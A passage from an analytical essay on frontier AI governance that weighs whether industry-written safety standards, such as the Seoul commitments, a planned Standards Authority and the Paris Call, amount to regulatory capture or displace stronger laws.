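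Khan may be right about the likely result, but weak self-regulation isn't necessarily capture. Trump had already pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, so companies did not need to persuade him to oppose them. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that lobbying led to his position or removed something stronger from the accord. Without that, the simpler explanation is that the administration got roughly the text it wanted.

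### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea became prominent in July, when Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, led by the US and funded by the developers, that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government.

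OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, people familiar with the plan said that the companies would go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have launched by early December.

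With the loss of federal oversight, the planned authority would look more like Responsible Care than FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has said what it could do to a member that ignored it.

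Judged by the five questions, the plan has two particular weaknesses. The companies that founded the authority could presumably amend its standards, and by certifying auditors it would help decide who may inspect its founders. The burden on competitors is harder to predict. A small developer could ignore the authority at first, but if large customers or insurers began to require its approval, meeting the founders' standards would become a condition of doing business. Governments could still write stricter rules, or they could adopt the authority's to save effort.

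In early 2024, none of Wei's interviewees thought that AI companies were seeking regulatory capture through the structure of governing bodies. The authority would give them the opportunity, but the history of the plan is also evidence against bad intent, since the companies reportedly asked for federal oversight and lost it because officials could not agree. A sceptic could answer that an industry may prefer a friendly overseer to a strict law, but that is a much milder charge than trying to escape oversight altogether.

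A separate objection concerns competition law. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and said the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations between competitors. FTC chair Ferguson did not name Anthropic and stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, but he replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

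Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere has an interest in the matter, because its safety framework scored lowest in the SaferAI ratings and it might have much to change. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture. But Cohere later signed the Paris Call, which governments helped to negotiate, so Gomez may object to who writes the rules rather than to having rules.

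Much of this dispute depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a test for biological risk, or a warning about a security flaw, need not reduce competition. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities already allowed companies to share information on cybersecurity, and OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. An agreement to delay new models is different, because customers would get fewer products and the companies might earn more from the old ones, although the delay could also prevent an accident. A competition authority would have trouble telling a safety measure from a cartel unless someone outside the three companies could check the danger they cited. This is another argument for the oversight that the plan no longer includes.

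### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November gives governments a larger role, but its clauses on outside evaluation are hard to reconcile. In the Dutch government's published version, all the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The authorities will oversee compliance, with credible and independent third-party evaluation. In a later clause, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

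A government could read the broad promise as the rule and the developers' clause as a minimum until national standards exist. A developer could reply that the narrower clause governs its own conduct, so it need only admit outside evaluators on the terms it already offers. The difference would have mattered in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. On the government's reading, Anthropic should follow whatever access rule a competent authority sets, while on the developer's reading it could answer that access had always depended on agreement.

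The words "established or recognized" allow an authority to recognise a standard it did not write, so a government could approve the Standards Authority's rules and treat compliance with them as enough, or reject them and write its own. The signatories did not name the competent authorities. The US companies OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but the US government has not, so US authorities have made no promise under the text to set or recognise standards.

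The verbs show how much each side was willing to promise. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' known risks and to having shutdown mechanisms for operations within their control. They only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and rigorous internal red-teaming, and "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers, but only recognize the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They say such laws are needed partly to give AI companies legal certainty.

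The burden on the companies depends on what they build. Shutdown mechanisms that work during training could require substantial engineering work at OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less at Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which may partly explain why the published lists of signatories differ.

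Critics have focused on enforcement rather than on who wrote the text. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, supported it. LawZero's support doesn't rule out capture, because an organisation that wants binding rules may still welcome a weak text, but it is some evidence that the declaration serves people other than the companies.

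| | White House accord | Standards Authority, as planned | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the authors | Audits and new controls, if they deliver them | Not yet clear | Shutdown mechanisms and disclosure, cheaper for smaller firms |
| Who can amend it | Companies set the standards, officials help set dates | Presumably the founding companies | No stated procedure |
| Who verifies it | An auditor each company hires | Auditors the authority certifies | National authorities and outside evaluators, with limits on access |
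| Whom it burdens | The six companies | Its members, and others if customers insist | The signatories |
| Can governments exceed it? | Yes, and the signatories mention future laws | Yes, though they may adopt its rules instead | Yes, and it relies on their standards |

None of the three meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture on the public evidence. The Standards Authority would be the easiest for its authors to control. The Paris Call has the best safeguard because its signatories accept standards that governments set, but this will have little effect until a government sets some.

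### Companies as witnesses, governments as authors

Governments could use companies' knowledge without letting them decide the rules. A law would first require developers to disclose their test methods, results and incidents to a public agency. The agency would use that material to draft a standard, invite comments from competitors and the public, and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each company's proposals. It would then make the standard binding and have its own testers check compliance. The food-safety regulators who learned from Pillsbury worked roughly like this, and the EU's code comes close, although companies can choose not to sign it.

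Such a standard would do better on most of the five questions. Leading developers would have to pay for whatever the agency added to their existing practice. They could ask for amendments but couldn't make them, and they would no longer be the only source of evidence that they comply. The agency could also limit the burden on small competitors, for example by tying the most expensive tests to a model's abilities rather than to the size of its developer. A government that wrote the rule could tighten it without first persuading every company to sign again.

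Capture could still happen inside the agency. Companies could withhold information, hire its best staff or overwhelm the rest with technical objections. Wei's interviewees expected more staff to move between government and industry once AI rules existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would be especially valuable to companies. The small American testing centre would find this hard to resist. An agency that small might copy a company's framework because it had no time to write anything else, and its approval would then give the framework an authority that a voluntary text lacks.

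A second objection is that an agency would fall behind the developers if it had to consult on every change. Setting only the required outcome, as the meat rule does for Salmonella, would help once a reliable test existed, but the companies may be the only ones able to design one for the newest dangers.

The transparency that Wei and colleagues call for would help most here. If an agency published which company proposed each clause, and what the agency deleted at a company's request, a critic could compare the drafts and look for the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture. If the British and South Korean governments had published that record after the Seoul summit, anyone could now look up who wanted each company to choose its own thresholds.

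## Whether the realistic alternative was no text at all

A published drafting record would also show whether anyone at Seoul proposed a stricter text and, if so, who turned it down. The defence depends on the answer, because its last premise is that the realistic alternative to a text based on company practice was no text.

Signing a weak text can also lower the chance of a stronger one later. Most research on this effect, called displacement, concerns pollution.

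### What "no text" would have meant

The leading developers were already writing safety frameworks, so company practice would have continued without the Seoul commitments. The shared text added promises from companies that had no framework, and a deadline for publishing one. The gain over having no text is limited to those additions, and is smaller than the value of everything the text describes.

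Governments could also have written a text themselves, or asked independent experts or a formal standards body such as ISO to write one. Or they could have kept the Seoul text and insisted on one more clause, such as a date for agreeing common thresholds or a duty to report incidents. This was probably the most readily available alternative. CSIS thinks the Seoul text "likely reflects an iterative negotiation process with AI firms" in the weeks before the summit. Companies that were pleased to be seen signing might have accepted slightly more, but nobody has shown that a government asked them to.

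### Stricter texts from governments

California came closest to enacting a stricter text. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put duties even on auditors, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit.

Defenders can take the veto of SB 1047 as evidence that a strict law was out of reach even in one state, let alone in an agreement among countries. But the bill lacked only the governor's signature, and CSIS notes that it had met significant pushback from industry. If companies help to defeat a strict text, its defeat is weak evidence that only a text based on their own practice was possible. A minister deciding what to sign next week can ignore this point, because the strict text is out of reach whatever the reason. Anyone judging the whole arrangement should consider it, because the companies helped to make their own practice the only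 option.

The claim that no better text was available is easier to believe for 2025 than for 2023. In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, which would have required developers to get government permission. That doesn't prove that any legislature would have passed a licensing law, but it counts against the claim that the companies would have accepted nothing stricter than the Seoul text. By 2025, the US government was opposing state rules on frontier AI.

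Washington returned to the subject in April 2026, after Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would keep models with major security implications from the public until they were proven safe. The June order set up only a voluntary framework, under which companies can give the government access to a model before release.

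The administration had the power to act. On 12 June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. But it was not willing to require a test before release.

The later draft order for a federally supervised standards body stalled even though, as Stan reported, the leading developers wanted one. Here a defender of standards based on developers' own practices can fairly say that the government made a stricter arrangement unavailable.

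### The September 2026 call

Governments showed in September 2026 that they would sign stricter language if companies didn't have to sign it too. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) names 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

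The leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

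The Paris Call, seven weeks later, had companies among its signatories. Its clause on outside evaluation commits developers only where evaluation is appropriate and consistent with existing arrangements. Comparing the two texts gives a rough idea of how much a text must be softened to get companies to sign. The comparison is imperfect because France and Britain backed only the Paris text, so some of the softening may have come from them, though Canada signed both.

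The September call is weaker evidence that a strict regime was feasible. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, and most of the leading developers are based in the first two. The leaders used the word "mandatory" in a demand on companies but didn't say who would enforce it. Signing required little of them, just as signing at Seoul required little of companies that already had frameworks.

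The leaders also started from company practice, since their first demand is for companies to develop safety protocols. Similarly, a 2025 open letter from scientists and former leaders called for a binding agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, and proposed building it on "existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. People who want much stricter rules than the Seoul text may therefore still find that text useful.

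AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the September call. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the US to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and to make developers liable. He argued that the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions (quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

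Spielkamp's proposal needs no new text, so it is an alternative to every kind of standard, including those written by governments. It would work best for harms that existing laws name, such as breaking into a computer system. It would do less about a model that could help design a weapon but had not yet helped anyone do so.

### Experts and formal standards bodies

Independent experts can write a strict text within a year or so, but they need a government to give it effect. They wrote the EU's code of practice under a law that already bound the companies. In California, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI when he vetoed SB 1047, and it appeared nine months later, in June 2025. The experts supported third-party evaluations, which legislators added to SB 53 as a requirement and later dropped.

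Governments and companies trust formal standards bodies, but these bodies struggle to keep up. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed praised the reputation, procedures and broad international membership of the three main bodies: ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. But their members have to reach consensus, which takes time.

International standards bodies have been slow to address language models, which became a mass product in late 2022 and early 2023. ISO and IEC published a document on treating unwanted bias in AI in 2024, but it does not specifically cover language models. Their glossary of AI terms dates from 2022, and they have been updating it to cover advanced systems. A standard on dangerous capabilities, where practice was much less settled, would probably have taken longer.

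Companies have also been slow to adopt existing AI standards. Interviewees said companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, but described it as an exception. Industry groups and government institutes publish guidance on the same subjects, so a company can often choose which document to follow.

A formal body wouldn't necessarily have been more open about who wrote the text. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on which organisations propose a standard or take part in drafting it, which is partly why they needed interviews.

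Governments could not have got a frontier AI standard from ISO by May 2024, but they could have signed the Seoul text and asked ISO to start work the same week. That project would now be two and a half years old.

### Mueller and Yoo's "second-best" argument

If every possible author of a standard has a serious drawback, it may be sensible to pick the least bad. Mueller and Yoo, both at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, make this case for private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). Private standards are voluntary ones that companies and others agree on through open processes.

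Supporters of this approach begin by describing an ideal system, which would be democratically accountable, expert, specific enough to guide developers, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. No real institution could manage all of this, because the aims conflict. Democratic procedures take time, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. The people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's, and those best placed to represent the public often lack that knowledge.

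Mueller and Yoo warn against what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy", which is rejecting a real arrangement because it falls short of an ideal that nobody could achieve. They instead compare private standards with conventional regulation, mainly the EU's AI Act and new state laws, and argue that standards do better. They say the people who write standards are closer to the technology and can respond faster when it changes, and that companies can try competing standards and learn which work. In their view, standards also apply across borders more easily than laws do.

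They concede that private standards are not binding, may lack democratic legitimacy and are open to capture by industry. They think careful design and government support can keep these problems manageable.

Their argument helps the defence less than it may seem to. The Seoul text falls between the standards they recommend and the broad ethical principles they consider too abstract to guide practice. A framework that one company writes for itself is even further from those standards. It is closer to what they call a de facto standard, such as Nvidia's CUDA software, which became standard because the market adopted it. They also say that their analysis mostly covers two combinations of institutions, while a complete one would cover them all. The EU's combination of a broad law with a detailed code could work better than either.

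The warning about the nirvana fallacy is still useful for both critics and defenders of the Seoul text. Critics who compare the text with a perfect treaty judge it unfairly, while defenders who compare it only with having no text set a standard that almost any text would meet.

### When a weak text is worth signing

Mueller and Yoo compare how well different arrangements would work, but a government also has to consider whether choosing one makes another less likely. A simple rule can account for both considerations.

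Suppose a strong regime, such as binding rules with independent inspection, would be worth V. Its chance of coming about is p0 if governments refuse a weak text and p1 if they sign it. The weak text is worth v in its own right. A government that refuses can expect p0 × V, and one that signs can expect v + p1 × V. Signing is better if:

v > (p0 − p1) × V

The right-hand side is the loss from displacement. The table uses V = 100, v = 10 and p0 = 0.30, so refusing is always worth 30.

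| Chance of a strong regime after signing (p1) | Cost of displacement | Value of signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 + 25 = 35 | Sign |
| 0.15 | 15 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Refuse |
| 0.35 | None | 10 + 35 = 45 | Sign |

With these numbers, a weak text is still worth signing if it lowers the chance of a strong regime by up to ten percentage points. In the last row, the ratchet works and signing raises that chance, so governments don't have to choose between a modest gain now and a larger one later.

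The rule counts v in full even if the strong regime arrives. If the strong regime replaces the weak text, v counts only when the strong regime doesn't arrive. The choices in the table stay the same, but the weak text is now worth adopting only if the loss it causes is no more than about eight points.

Signing a weak text could also delay a strong regime. Suppose the strong regime is worth 10 a year and the weak text is worth 1 a year. If signing delays the strong regime by one year, governments lose 10 and gain 1 for every year until it arrives. Signing leaves them better off only if the strong regime would otherwise have been more than nine years away.

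The rule also means that a defender doesn't have to prove the alternative was literally nothing. It is enough that the chance of a strong regime was smaller than the weak text's value as a share of the strong regime's, which is 10% here. The loss from displacement can never exceed p0 × V, because a weak text can't remove more chance of a strong regime than there was. If p0 was 0.08, the loss is at most 8, so a weak text worth 10 would be worth signing even if it ended all hope of something stronger.

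Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the rule helps explain why people who agree about politics may still disagree about the Seoul text. Someone who thinks a strong regime would be fifty times as valuable as the weak text will accept the text only if it lowers the chance of a strong regime by at most two percentage points. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe without strong rules should worry more about displacement than people who expect modest harms.

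### Whether voluntary rules displace laws

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can restrain themselves to prevent a law. In their model, consumers have to spend money and effort to get political action. Companies can deter them from seeking it by voluntarily giving them part of what they want.

Suppose a law against pollution would be worth 50 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 20, leaving them with 30. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth 31, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. Consumers then stop campaigning and end up with 31 instead of 30, while the companies avoid the rest of the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues work out the conditions under which both sides gain from displacement in this way.

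For this to carry over to AI, people have to know what the voluntary measure is worth. If they believe it gives them 31 when it gives them 10, they stop campaigning and end up 20 worse off than with the law. They could easily make this mistake, since most people can't check whether a company guards its model weights well. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reviews earlier research and likewise concludes that any benefit depends on a company's initiative being genuine.

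Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that companies responded by reducing their releases. The proxy is imperfect, because people who join such groups may also pressure companies in other ways. The test also doesn't show that these reductions prevented any law.

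If the same is true of AI, v depends partly on p0. Companies that expect a law have more reason to offer a serious voluntary text, so a government that rules out legislation in advance will probably get a worse one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, activists who can boycott it and, in some versions, a regulator. Without a regulator, the company restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain from that. When there is a regulator, the company restrains itself to head off public regulation. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay, which the calculation above suggests can be a serious drawback. The difference between the two settings matters for AI because no international regulator existed in 2024, but California and the EU had legislatures ready to act.

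*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that voluntary programmes weaken the demand for laws. In its experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary programmes to protect the environment. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The officials' response is the most worrying for AI, because officials decide which rules to propose.

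The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported it only when nearly all of them did. This is a problem for the defence, because a floor also works best when everyone joins. The more complete a voluntary floor becomes, the more likely it is to satisfy people who would otherwise ask for a law. The White House accord, which most of the leading American developers support, is therefore more likely to displace legislation than the Paris Call, which lacks Google and Meta and should displace little.

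These experiments measured what people said they wanted, and laws depend on much more than that. They were also about pollution, on which voters already have opinions. In two experimental studies on other subjects, announcing that companies had changed a practice could instead raise public support for a law requiring it, apparently because the announcement alerted people to the problem, although the response varied with their politics. Nobody seems to have run either kind of experiment on frontier AI. An experimenter could do so fairly easily by telling some officials about the Seoul commitments before asking all of them about mandatory testing.

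### A race with pledges and penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies AI with a mathematical model instead of real companies. Two developers race for a large prize. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them, which is cheaper and 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

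In a simplified version where rushing carries a 60% risk of losing the prize, two careful developers split the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one is careful, the other wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but has a 40% chance of keeping it, so it can expect 0.6 and its rival 0. If both rush, each can expect 0.3. Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were careful than if both rushed.

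At that speed, the conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below 33% the developers do better if both rush, and above 78% they tend to choose care without outside pressure.

Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge before the race, and the pledge took effect only if both agreed. If a developer broke its pledge, either its rival or an outside institution punished it by slowing it down, and a rival that did this also lost something itself. A developer that refused to pledge faced no penalty. In the simulations, successful strategies spread by imitation through a population of 100.

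Pledges with penalties worked well. In the lower part of the range where there is a conflict, the most common strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge and punish anyone who broke it. Developers using this strategy also rushed if a rival refused to pledge, so the rival gained no advantage over them by refusing. At low risk, developers who openly declined to pledge did best. Penalizing everyone who rushed could slow these developers down for no benefit. When punishing hurt the punisher a lot relative to its effect, some developers pledged and then cheated.

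The Seoul commitments have no penalties, so the model supports them only if public criticism has the same effect as penalties. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a violator's reputation might have that effect. Their result supports California's law, which penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, more strongly than it supports the voluntary text on which legislators drew.

Two assumptions make pledges look better than they might be in practice. The model assumes that only two developers race at a time, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. The more serious assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. If it also harmed the public, rushing would be unacceptable at risks much lower than 33%, and a rule that lets developers refuse to pledge would be harder to defend.

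The model also leaves out the possibility that a parliament passes a law later. It can help estimate v, the value of a voluntary text, but not how much such a text lowers the chance of a strong regime.

### How much there was to displace

Even without the Seoul commitments, an international regime was probably very unlikely in May 2024. In 2025, Semafor still thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down for the sake of red lines, and no strong regime could work without those two countries. The commitments could therefore have displaced little internationally, and were probably worth signing even if their effects were modest. The remaining complaint is about the extra clause that governments may not have asked for.

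Standards based on company practice could have displaced more within countries, where bills such as California's SB 1047 came close to becoming law. But there is no good evidence that the Seoul text helped to defeat SB 1047, and the legislators who passed SB 53 a year later treated voluntary frameworks as a reason to legislate. At most, company practice led California to pass a weaker law than it otherwise would have.

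Since the containment failures of 2026, more than twenty leaders have asked for mandatory testing, and companies have accepted outside auditors in the White House accord. A strong regime is still far from certain, but its chances have probably risen since Seoul. A voluntary text signed today could therefore displace more than the Seoul text could, so it has to be worth more to justify the risk.

Britain will probably face this choice first. In November 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI development with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia present. That week, Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted world leaders to ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press. Every developer could accept principles such as keeping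 humans in control and making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" without changing its practices much. If leaders run out of time, they may be tempted to endorse similar principles as the global agreement.
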